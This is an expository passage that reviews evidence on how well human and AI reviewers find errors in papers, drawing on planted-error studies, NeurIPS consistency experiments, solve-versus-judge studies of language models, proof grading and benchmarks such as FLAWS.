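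The *BMJ* experiment also shows that reviewers can reach the right verdict without finding most of a paper's errors. The doctored papers were so poor that rejection was the right recommendation, and 76% of the untrained group recommended rejecting the second paper, even though they had found only about two of its nine major errors on average. One or two serious faults are enough to justify rejection, but a review that identifies only those can leave the editor, the authors and future readers unaware of most of what is wrong.

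Reviewers probably missed some of the errors because they put in limited effort. Schroter and colleagues note that reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. Their reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, so some may have tried less hard than usual and others harder. Godlee and colleagues could partly check whether knowing about the study mattered, because one of their groups did not know and received the paper as an ordinary review request. They pooled this group with a matching group that did know, and the pooled reviewers found an average of 1.9 weaknesses, about as many as the other reviewers. Knowing about the study is therefore unlikely to be the only reason reviewers missed so much.

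Reviewers also miss naturally occurring errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A recall of 20% to 33% is thus a fair estimate for a typical medical journal reviewer, who is unpaid and has a few hours to spare, but it underestimates what a capable, motivated scientist could find in a week. An AI reviewer with higher recall than this improves on current practice, but may still find fewer errors than a determined expert.

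### Two committees for the same papers

Unlike planted errors, a paper's overall worth has no known answer, so NeurIPS measured how often its reviewers agree. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers picked about 10% of submissions at random and had two independent committees review each one. They reported the 2014 experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

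| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If the conference had rerun its reviewing with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. If decisions had been random, about three quarters would have changed. The kappa coefficient, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.34 for 2021. This slightly overstates agreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

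The 77% agreement that Leike cited as a sign that reviewing works comes from these results. His other figure, 94% agreement on which papers deserved a prominent slot, is much weaker evidence than it seems, because one committee chose 29 papers for such slots, the other chose 25, and only three were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence used a simple model to estimate how much of a review score comes from the paper and how much from the reviewer. It splits the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ into three parts:

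$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the score on which all reviewers of the paper agree, $b_j$ is how generously the reviewer tends to score, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave these terms variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share. The shared half may still be inaccurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both picked papers by the number of references.

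Some of the disagreement came from missed errors. After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of answers, respondents called the paper borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The conference found what it considered a fatal flaw in four papers that one committee had accepted, and eventually rejected them. Only 7% of respondents thought the other committee's decision was right, while 45% stood by their own committee's.

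Citations offer a rough check on whether reviewers can recognise important work, since publication in a well-known venue can itself attract citations. Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and citations seven years later. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting the best ones. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found in *What Do Editors Maximize?* that referees' recommendations at four leading economics journals strongly predicted citations. The two results are compatible if reviewers can roughly sort the full range of submissions but cannot rank the papers near the top.

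Authors were not reliable judges of their own work either. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, the typical author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the real rate was about 26%. Authors with one accepted and one rejected paper ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. This could mean that the committees were wrong, but co-authors also disagreed about how to rank their joint papers about a third of the time.

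These figures limit what we can learn about an AI reviewer from verdict-level agreement, which is how closely its scores or decisions match those of human reviewers. A second human committee matched the first on 77% of papers, so an AI reviewer with the same score on the same mix of papers would be about as consistent with the committee as other humans are, but that would not show that it can find errors. Human reviewers also raise different points. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that, in 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, one reviewer's comments covered only 25.8% of another's. An AI reviewer that raises points a human reviewer did not is therefore behaving much like a second human.

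The human standard also depends on who the reviewers are. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI conferences have grown so fast that they match papers to reviewers automatically, and many reviewers are inexperienced or work in other areas. An AI system that performs as well as the average conference reviewer may be only as good as someone who does not know the field.

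## Experiments in which the same model solves problems and judges solutions

Studies of scientists have had to use careers as a stand-in for research ability, but language models allow a more direct comparison. In a paired experiment, researchers give a model a problem to solve, then show it someone else's solution to the same problem and ask whether that solution is right. Because the problems have known answers, researchers can score both tasks.

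These experiments can test whether models that are better at solving problems are also better at judging solutions. They can also test whether a single model judges best on the problems it can solve. The two tests can give different results. For example, a strong model may do better than a weak one at both tasks and still misjudge answers to problems it has just solved.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

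*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI. The researchers trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage (generation), say whether a summary had a flaw (discrimination), and describe the flaw (critique). Leike's figure that people found 50% more flaws with a model's help comes from this work.

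The quality of a summary and the accuracy of a judgment are measured in different units, so Saunders and colleagues measured how much each ability could improve the summaries. For generation, they took the average quality of a single summary. For discrimination, the model wrote two summaries and picked the one it considered less flawed. For critique, the model criticised both summaries, people rated how serious each valid criticism was, and the summary with the less serious criticism was selected.

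Both ways of picking gave better summaries than picking at random, so the models could judge their own work to some extent. Discrimination also beat critique, so the models could often tell that a summary was worse without being able to say why. This difference did not shrink in larger models, but it depended on the task. Critique did better than discrimination on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

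Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their criticisms. They also suggested a less interesting explanation, that a model may recognise the writing style of people who tend to write flawed summaries. The distinction between discrimination and critique matters for reviewing because an author can do little with a low score without a reason.

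### The generative AI paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that AI models learn to produce expert-like work more easily than they learn to understand it, whereas people usually have to understand something before they can produce it. In one test, models had to pick the right answer from several options. In another, they had to answer questions about text they had just written. GPT-4, for example, wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

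The first test compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On 10 of them, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right ones. Scores for picking answers depended heavily on how subtle the wrong options were. When picking the right summary of a news article, GPT-4 scored 100% against obviously wrong options and 19% against subtly wrong ones.

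This does not contradict the OpenAI result. Saunders and colleagues compared a model's judging with its own writing, while the paradox is that a model judges worse than a person who writes equally well. The evidence for the paradox also has weaknesses. Crowd workers decided whether the written answers were good, and they often preferred GPT-4's because they were longer and more elegant. In the test with questions about the model's own text, the researchers assumed people would answer almost perfectly and used that as the standard for comparison.

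A follow-up, *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024), described GPT-4 answering a question correctly and then marking the same answer wrong. Later studies have found many more failures of this kind, but whether models produce solutions better than they judge them depends on the task. Models that solve more problems usually judge better too.

### Whether better solvers are better judges

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then chose the better of its own answer and another model's, with the models' names hidden. They counted only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and showed each pair in both orders because models often favour the answer in a particular position.

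| Benchmark | Content | Correlation between solving and judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics problems | 0.795 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge | 0.708 |
| MBPP+ | Short programming tasks | 0.899 |

The experimental design produces part of these high correlations, because one of the two answers always came from the judge itself. A model that gave the correct answer in 90% of the pairs could score 90% as a judge by always choosing its own answer. The models did tend to favor their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B, the best solver, preferred its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 when it was wrong and the other model was right. Letting models reason at length before the verdict reduced this bias.

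*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models each judge answers from all 15, one answer at a time, on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Better solvers were generally better judges, but the relation depended on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability. On easy problems, solving ability made little difference to judging, and on hard ones the relation was not linear.

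Zhou and colleagues also found that judges were better at recognising correct answers on easy problems, but not consistently better at catching wrong ones. Error detection depended instead on the solver's strength, with strong solvers making mistakes that were much harder to detect than those of weak solvers. If this is also true of research, a fixed AI reviewer will miss a growing share of errors as the research agents it checks improve, even if the agents make fewer errors overall.

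### Judging a problem the model can solve

A hypothetical example shows how one model's solving and judging scores relate. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems. It then judges one proposed answer to each problem, and half of the proposed answers are right. It judges correctly on 72 of the 80 problems it solved (90%) and 10 of the 20 it failed (50%), so its overall judging accuracy is 82%. Its solve-to-judge gap, the share of solved problems on which it misjudges the proposed answer, is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

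The model's scores of 82% for judging and 80% for solving can't be compared directly, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no judgements right but solves almost no open problems. If the model guesses whenever it can't tell whether an answer is right, a score of 82% means that it could tell on 64 problems and guessed on 36, getting 18 of those right. It can therefore judge 64 answers but solve 80 problems. The formula for the generator–verifier gap makes the same correction and gives 0.64 − 0.80 = −0.16. Guessing also makes the solve-to-judge gap look too small. On the 80 solved problems, the model could tell on 64 and guessed on 16, so it failed to use its knowledge on 20% of them rather than 10%.

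If most of the proposed answers are right, a model can score well by judging every answer right, so its score needs a larger correction. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore defines a measure that subtracts the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict.

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the solve-to-judge gap, which measures how often a model picks the worse of two answers to a problem it can solve. The gap ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across models. Random choice would give a gap of 50%, so the worst models were closer to guessing than to perfect judgement.

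One of their examples is a school mathematics problem. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the task is to find a point that must lie on $y = f(x)$ and add its coordinates. Substituting $x = 4$ gives $f(8) = 2$, so the answer is 8 + 2 = 10. The small model Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly. It was then given two solutions, one with the answer 10 and one with the answer 4, and it criticised the correct one and chose the wrong one.

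When Sun and colleagues supplied the right answer, all the models judged solutions with about 95% accuracy. The models could therefore compare a solution with an answer, but often failed to work out or use that answer while judging. Training that rewarded Qwen2.5-7B both for solving the problem first and for reaching the right verdict reduced its average gap from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the solving raised the gap to 44.5%, so more practice at solving did not by itself improve the model's judging.

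These comparisons can overstate the link between solving and judging, because the proposed answers are more often right on questions the judge can solve. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge answers from three generally weaker ones. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's judgments had an F1 score of 91% on questions it had answered correctly and 35% on the rest. But the judges approved too many answers. Mistral Large 2, for example, marked answers to the same questions correct 22 percentage points more often than it should have. Weak models and judges both tend to get the easy questions right, so a judge that approves nearly everything will score best on the questions it can answer.

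Lin and colleagues removed this effect with a partial correlation, which measures how two things are related after allowing for a third. Let $G$ be 1 if the judge solves the problem, $J$ be 1 if its verdict is correct, and $A$ be 1 if the answer under judgement is correct, with each being 0 otherwise. Then

$$r_{GJ \mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\, r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

where $r_{GJ}$ is the ordinary correlation between $G$ and $J$, and so on. Across 11 models and three sets of tasks, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3, and none was above 0.5. Some of the low values come from school mathematics problems that the judges nearly always solved, which left few failures to compare. On the harder MMLU Pro questions, though, the values were also only 0.13 to 0.29. Solving a problem helped a model judge it, but much less than the raw scores suggested.

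The link between solving and judging became stronger when the judge saw its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values exceeded 0.5. Showing the earlier answer improves judging only if that answer is usually right. On MMLU Pro, it helped models that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

The distortion that Lin and colleagues found probably affects the results of *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, March 2026). In this study, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tried to solve 800 mathematics problems. They also checked a worked solution to each, naming the first wrong step or reporting that there was none. Their checking was 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate on problems they had solved than on those they had not. But they correctly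 approved 73% to 97% of the sound solutions, while locating the first error in only 5% to 10% of the flawed ones. If the problems they could not solve more often came with flawed solutions, which seems likely, that alone could produce much of the gap in accuracy.

The low scores on flawed solutions may also be a poor measure of whether the models noticed errors. One solution stated that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 correctly objected but was marked wrong because it labeled the step as 3, while the answer key counts from 0 and lists it as 2. A model that usually counted from 1 would be marked wrong on most flawed solutions even if it understood every error.

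Zhang and colleagues also describe two problems that GPT-4 failed to solve, though it approved a correct solution to each. Because it approved most solutions, these cases are weak evidence that judging is a separate skill from solving.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Factual questions give the clearest examples of models judging better than they produce. Davidson and colleagues controlled exactly what a model had seen by inventing facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on sentences stating these facts, then asked each model to name the cure, confirm the correct one and reject a false one.

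All the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. For a time, some verified well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. Further training on unrelated facts damaged production much more than verification. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real facts, such as old basketball scores. They could do neither task on facts with little coverage, could verify but not produce facts with more coverage, and could do both on facts with the most coverage.

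When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models produced the new answer, but when verifying answers they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training data did not indicate that the old answer was now false. An AI reviewer might similarly accept a claim that later research has overturned, even if the same model would give the current answer when asked directly.

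A model can recognise a fact without working anything out, but it usually needs to reason through a solution to judge it. This helps explain why models can judge facts before they can produce them, while in mathematics their judging often lags behind their solving. Reviewing a research paper requires both kinds of checking, since the reviewer has to know the earlier literature and follow the argument.

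### Writing and grading proofs

Mathematical proof is the task in these experiments that is closest to research. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and a judge has to follow a long argument in which one false step can invalidate the rest. A theorem can also have many valid proofs, so the judge cannot just check whether a proof matches its own.

By 2025, the best models could judge whether a proof was correct almost as accurately as people could. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) tested models on 292 AI-written proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 judged 89.3% of them correctly, compared with a human baseline of 90.4%. Rejecting every proof would have scored 64%. The human figure comes from a larger set of proofs that two people had graded, so the comparison is approximate. All but one of the models were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs,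 which is a problem for a research agent that has to check its own work.

Assigning partial credit is harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in model solutions to a 2025 American mathematics competition and asked 20 AI models to grade the results from 0 to 7. Two human experts agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.76, a measure of agreement that counts larger disagreements more heavily. None of the models agreed with the experts that well.

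*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones at judging competition proofs, but up to 25% less consistent when judging the same proof again. Better instructions enabled a model as small as Qwen3.5-35B to match Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of the gap came from smaller models not using skills they already had.

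The most informative paired experiment on proofs is in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models and model settings on undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. Mathematicians with doctoral training marked 888 AI-written proofs and recorded where each invalid proof went wrong. A model got full credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified the flaw.

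Thirty-one doctoral-level problems appeared in both the writing and the grading tests. The table gives results for six of the models on these problems. The last column is the F1 score of the two grading columns, which is low if either column is low.

| Model | Own proofs correct (%) | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Overall grading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
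| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 99.5 | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 | 48.5 |

Across all 11 models, skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the overall grading score. (A rank correlation compares the models' order rather than their exact scores.) This low figure combines two opposite relations. Models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more of the invalid proofs (a correlation of 0.78) but also to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). When GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs in the full test, it had almost always treated a harmless omission or a choice of notation as a serious error.

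With only 11 entries, the correlations of 0.21 and −0.49 could easily be due to chance, but the correlation of 0.78 probably isn't. The test used proofs that an AI grader had graded inconsistently, so the scores understate how well models judge ordinary proofs. An automatic grader scored the models' own proofs, though it agreed well with experts on other proofs.

GPT-5.5 often missed kinds of error that it rarely made. Of its 94 failed proofs, 2 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, and 26 had reasoning errors. Of the 112 invalid proofs by other models that it wrongly accepted, 25 had structural errors and 74 had reasoning errors. Some of this difference must come from the other models making more such errors, but a model that can avoid a mistake in its own work will not necessarily notice it in someone else's.

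Scoring only a model's verdicts overstates how well it understands what is wrong with a proof. Models scored an average of 12 percentage points lower on invalid proofs when they had to explain the flaw as well as reject the proof. The difference came from proofs they had rejected for a wrong or incomplete reason, much as the *BMJ*'s reviewers rejected papers without finding most of the errors.

The automatic grader is good evidence that judging can be trained separately from proving. Kong, Wu and colleagues built it from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which wrote correct proofs for only 27% of the undergraduate problems. They trained it on about 2,000 expert assessments and some repaired proofs, then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 proofs held back from training, its F1 score for verdicts rose from 61.5 to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5,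 a far better prover. GPT-5.5 was not given eight runs, but the trained grader scored 79.1 with only one.

### From short problems to research

In most of these experiments, the judge can solve the problem again in a few minutes. That is probably why models that solve problems well also tend to judge solutions well, and why supplying the answer makes weak judges nearly as good as strong ones. A reviewer of an empirical paper has no answer key and can rarely repeat the work. A high score for judging mathematics answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can review research, and a high score for solving mathematics problems is even weaker evidence.

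On longer tasks, a model may be able to succeed without recognising that it has. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each command-line task, all by the same small model, and had them pick the one most likely to have worked. On one benchmark, the large model GLM-5.2 achieved 65% of the possible improvement over picking at random, while small models achieved 41% to 45%. Small models could often complete a task given enough attempts, but they were much worse at telling which attempt had worked. A research agent that runs many experiments faces the same difficulty when it chooses which result to put in the paper.

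Models' tendency to approve plausible work is likely to carry over to research, since it appeared with mathematics answers, worked solutions and proofs. It may be worse in research, because a paper gives a reviewer fewer ways to prove that something is wrong. The exact correlations are much less likely to carry over, because they varied with the difficulty of the problem and the source of the wrong answers, and many come from models that developers have since replaced.

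Even judging proofs leaves out a large part of reviewing, because an empirical paper, unlike a proof, does not contain all the evidence needed to check it. None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell an important question from a trivial one, because the person who set the problem had already decided it was worth solving.

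## Tests of reviewing that use papers with known errors

In the *BMJ* experiment, the researchers planted the errors in three papers themselves. Known-error tests of AI reviewers usually use a language model to plant them, which makes it practical to include hundreds of papers.

### How FLAWS works

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) created 713 altered versions of machine learning papers, each with one error meant to invalidate a main claim. They started with 623 papers that ICML accepted in 2025, because papers that have passed peer review are less likely to contain another serious error, which a model might report instead of the planted one. The papers first appeared online after January 2025, too late to be in the training data of most of the tested models. Otherwise, a model could have found the error by remembering the original and noticing what had changed.

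Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 planted the errors. Each model listed a paper's main claims, then undermined each one by rewriting a passage, or several if the rest of the paper would otherwise make the error obvious. Under the instructions, each error had to be conceptual, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone. Gemini produced 4,025 errors and GPT-5 produced 9,154.

Xi and colleagues then filtered out errors that were too obvious. A fresh copy of the model that had planted the errors removed any passage that openly stated something was wrong or only repeated a limitation already stated in the paper. It also removed errors it rated as too easy. Finally, it was told that one of the claims in each doctored paper was broken and tried to find the error, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. In a manual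 check of 118 errors, 110 were valid, and most of the others only restated assumptions or known limitations.

The model under test reads the doctored paper as a PDF and returns up to ten passages that it thinks contain errors, with the most serious first. A length limit stops it from quoting half the paper. A program then compares each returned passage $x$ with each passage $y$ that contains the planted error:

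$$S(x, y) = 1 - \frac{d(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$$

Here $d(x, y)$ is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn $x$ into $y$, and the bars denote length in words. If both passages have 20 words and differ in four of them, the similarity is 0.8. The program also compares parts of longer passages. The model gets credit if any similarity exceeds 0.5, or if a language model judges that the passages refer to the same error. This automatic method gave the same verdict as two human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed on whether a model had found the error.

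A model can get credit for quoting the right passage even if it misunderstands the error. As with verdicts on proofs, the scores may therefore overstate how well models understand the errors they find.

The table shows the percentage of errors each model found, counting only its first passage, its first three, or all ten.

| Model | First passage | First three | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 |
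| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 |

Some of the difference in the last column comes from how much the models reported. GPT-5 typically returned nine passages and Gemini only four.

The scores are low partly because of the filtering. In the last filter, Gemini and GPT-5 each found about half of the remaining errors, and the test contains only errors they missed. FLAWS is therefore useful for comparing models, but 39% is not an estimate of what share of fatal errors GPT-5 would find in ordinary papers.

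### Newer models, prompts and tools

Tests from 2026 report much higher scores. They use different papers and errors, so the higher scores may reflect both better models and errors that are easier to find.

For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors of mathematics, fact, reasoning and experimental design into papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when it read the whole paper at once and 71.6% when it ran inside OpenAIReview, a program that has the model check one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. The program helped most with errors in prose, which often involve passages far apart in the paper.

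GPT-5.5 was also the best system in Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, where it caught 71 of 100 errors in ten psychology papers, while Reviewer3, a commercial service, caught 30. Different systems caught different errors, so together they found 93. Nguyen and colleagues' six models reached 83.3% when combined. But combining reviewers also combines their false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked how many were right.

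In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how much the instructions given to AI reviewers affect how many errors they find. They inserted 357 errors into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all published after the models' training data ended. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. They gave the models either a simple request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the percentage of errors found.

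| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

A model can therefore score low with a short prompt because it did not look for errors, even if it could have found them. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI reviewers that write ordinary reviews. It used 115 papers with one inserted error each and counted an error as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. The best system found 27% of the errors. Some of the errors counted as missed were in its working notes but not in its review, so an editor would not have seen them. The systems used open models, some of them small, which probably also lowered the scores.

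Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.7 with the long prompt. On the astrophysics papers, it caught 91% of numerical errors by writing and running short programs, while the same model without tools caught 79%. With the short prompt, it wrote no programs and caught 42%.

Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Zubeldia and colleagues built their own reviewer, SKEPTHICAL, which has to read them. On astrophysics papers, it caught 47% of the errors about what a cited paper said, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage on machine learning papers, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature in training. In this test, AI judges decided which errors each review had found, and a person checked their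 verdicts on only one paper.

### The *BMJ* test repeated with AI reviewers

The highest scores come from an October 2026 preprint (a paper posted before journal publication) on the medical site medRxiv. Brian and colleagues, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California, gave 15 models an updated version of the *BMJ* test. *Large Language Models Found Methodological Errors in Clinical Studies Better than People* (Гоменюк, 2026), from the Russian science site N+1, describes two sets of manuscripts. The first was the set that 607 people had reviewed in the earlier experiment. The second contained randomised trials from 2026 with the same 14 types of error, so models were less likely to be able to rely on memory. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them.

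*AI Checked Medical Research. Are People No Longer Needed?*, from the Polish site Geekweek, reports that the models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 found the most errors, 96% overall and up to 99% on the newer papers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

This is strong evidence that current models find more of these errors than typical journal reviewers do. Memory is unlikely to explain the result, since Opus 5.5 did at least as well on the new papers. Favouritism by the Anthropic judges is also unlikely to explain it, since an OpenAI model scored almost as high. But the human figure comes from the earlier experiment, so the comparison does not show how AI would do against a determined expert.

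Clinical trials may also suit AI reviewers unusually well because medicine has a detailed standard for reporting them, called CONSORT. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes it as a minimum set of recommendations for methods and results. A model that knows the standard can check a paper against it item by item. The computational biologist Heng Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but he argues in *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) that the experiment has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

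Gomenyuk, who wrote the N+1 article, adds that an error in a paper does not prove that the study itself was flawed. For example, researchers may assign patients to treatments properly but fail to report how they did it. The AI reviewer would be right to point out the omission, but the trial's result could still be sound.

### Errors that were already there

Inserted errors may differ from the ones authors make. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for real errors in 2,500 published AI papers from NeurIPS, the conference ICLR and the journal TMLR. One copy of GPT-5 listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations. A second copy removed false alarms and marked mistakes that might affect the results or mislead readers.

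The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers. Most were minor, but 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers had at least one that it classed as substantive. In one paper, the checker found a dataset size that was overstated a hundredfold. It had no search tool, so the real size must have come from its training.

The average number of errors the checker found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices do not fully explain the increase, because the average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages.

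Bianchi and colleagues themselves examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They examined only papers in which the checker had reported a substantive mistake, so its precision on other papers could differ. To estimate recall, they inserted 90 errors into copies of five papers that team members had co-authored, and the checker found 60% of the inserted errors.

These figures give a rough estimate of the number of real mistakes per paper. If 83% of the 4.7 reported mistakes are real, the checker finds about 3.9 per paper. If those are 60% of the total, the average paper has about 6.5. This last estimate depends on inserted errors being as easy to find as real ones, which nobody has established.

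Other benchmarks test AI reviewers on papers that authors have withdrawn or other researchers have criticised publicly. Xi and colleagues describe two of these. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used papers withdrawn from a preprint site and the authors' notes explaining why, but the notes often did not identify the exact error. Son and colleagues (2025) had people locate the errors, and their final set has 91 errors in 83 papers. Having people locate the errors gives a more reliable answer key but takes much more work.

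Tests that use real errors have other problems. A withdrawn paper may contain mistakes besides the one its authors reported, so a model can lose marks for a valid criticism. The model may also have seen the withdrawal notice or be able to look it up, whereas *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that searching online does not directly reveal an inserted error. These tests also include only errors that somebody noticed, so they may leave out the ones that are hardest to find.

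### How often an alarm is right

Every paper in FLAWS contains a planted error, so the test cannot measure how a reviewer would treat sound papers, which is a serious limitation when most papers are sound.

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60% of papers with a fatal error and wrongly flags 10% of sound papers. The table shows its results on 1,000 papers.

| | Half the papers are flawed | One in 20 is flawed |
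|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 500 | 50 |
| Flawed papers flagged | 300 | 30 |
| Sound papers flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 300 of 350 (86%) | 30 of 125 (24%) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases. The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of papers that are flawed before anyone reviews them. If $r$ is the share of flawed papers that the reviewer catches, $f$ is the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags, and $p$ is the base rate, then

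$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

When one paper in 20 is flawed, the reviewer would have to wrongly flag only about 0.5% of sound papers, instead of 10%, for 86% of its alarms to be correct. At 10%, an editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject about three sound papers for each flawed one. The reviewer could still help the editor decide which papers to check first, because the 125 papers it flags out of 1,000 include 30 of the 50 flawed ones.

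Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running their reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers. For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. But this is a share of complaints, so it cannot replace the 10% of papers in the example. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module classified these complaints, which may have favoured SKEPTHICAL.

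Nearly every paper seems to contain some mistake, so a reviewer that flagged every paper with a mistake would flag almost all of them. To be useful for decisions, it also has to recognise which mistakes are serious. Bianchi and colleagues' checker did this fairly well. It marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive. The human checkers agreed on 62 of those, but also judged 24 others substantive that it had considered minor.

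### What a known-error test can measure

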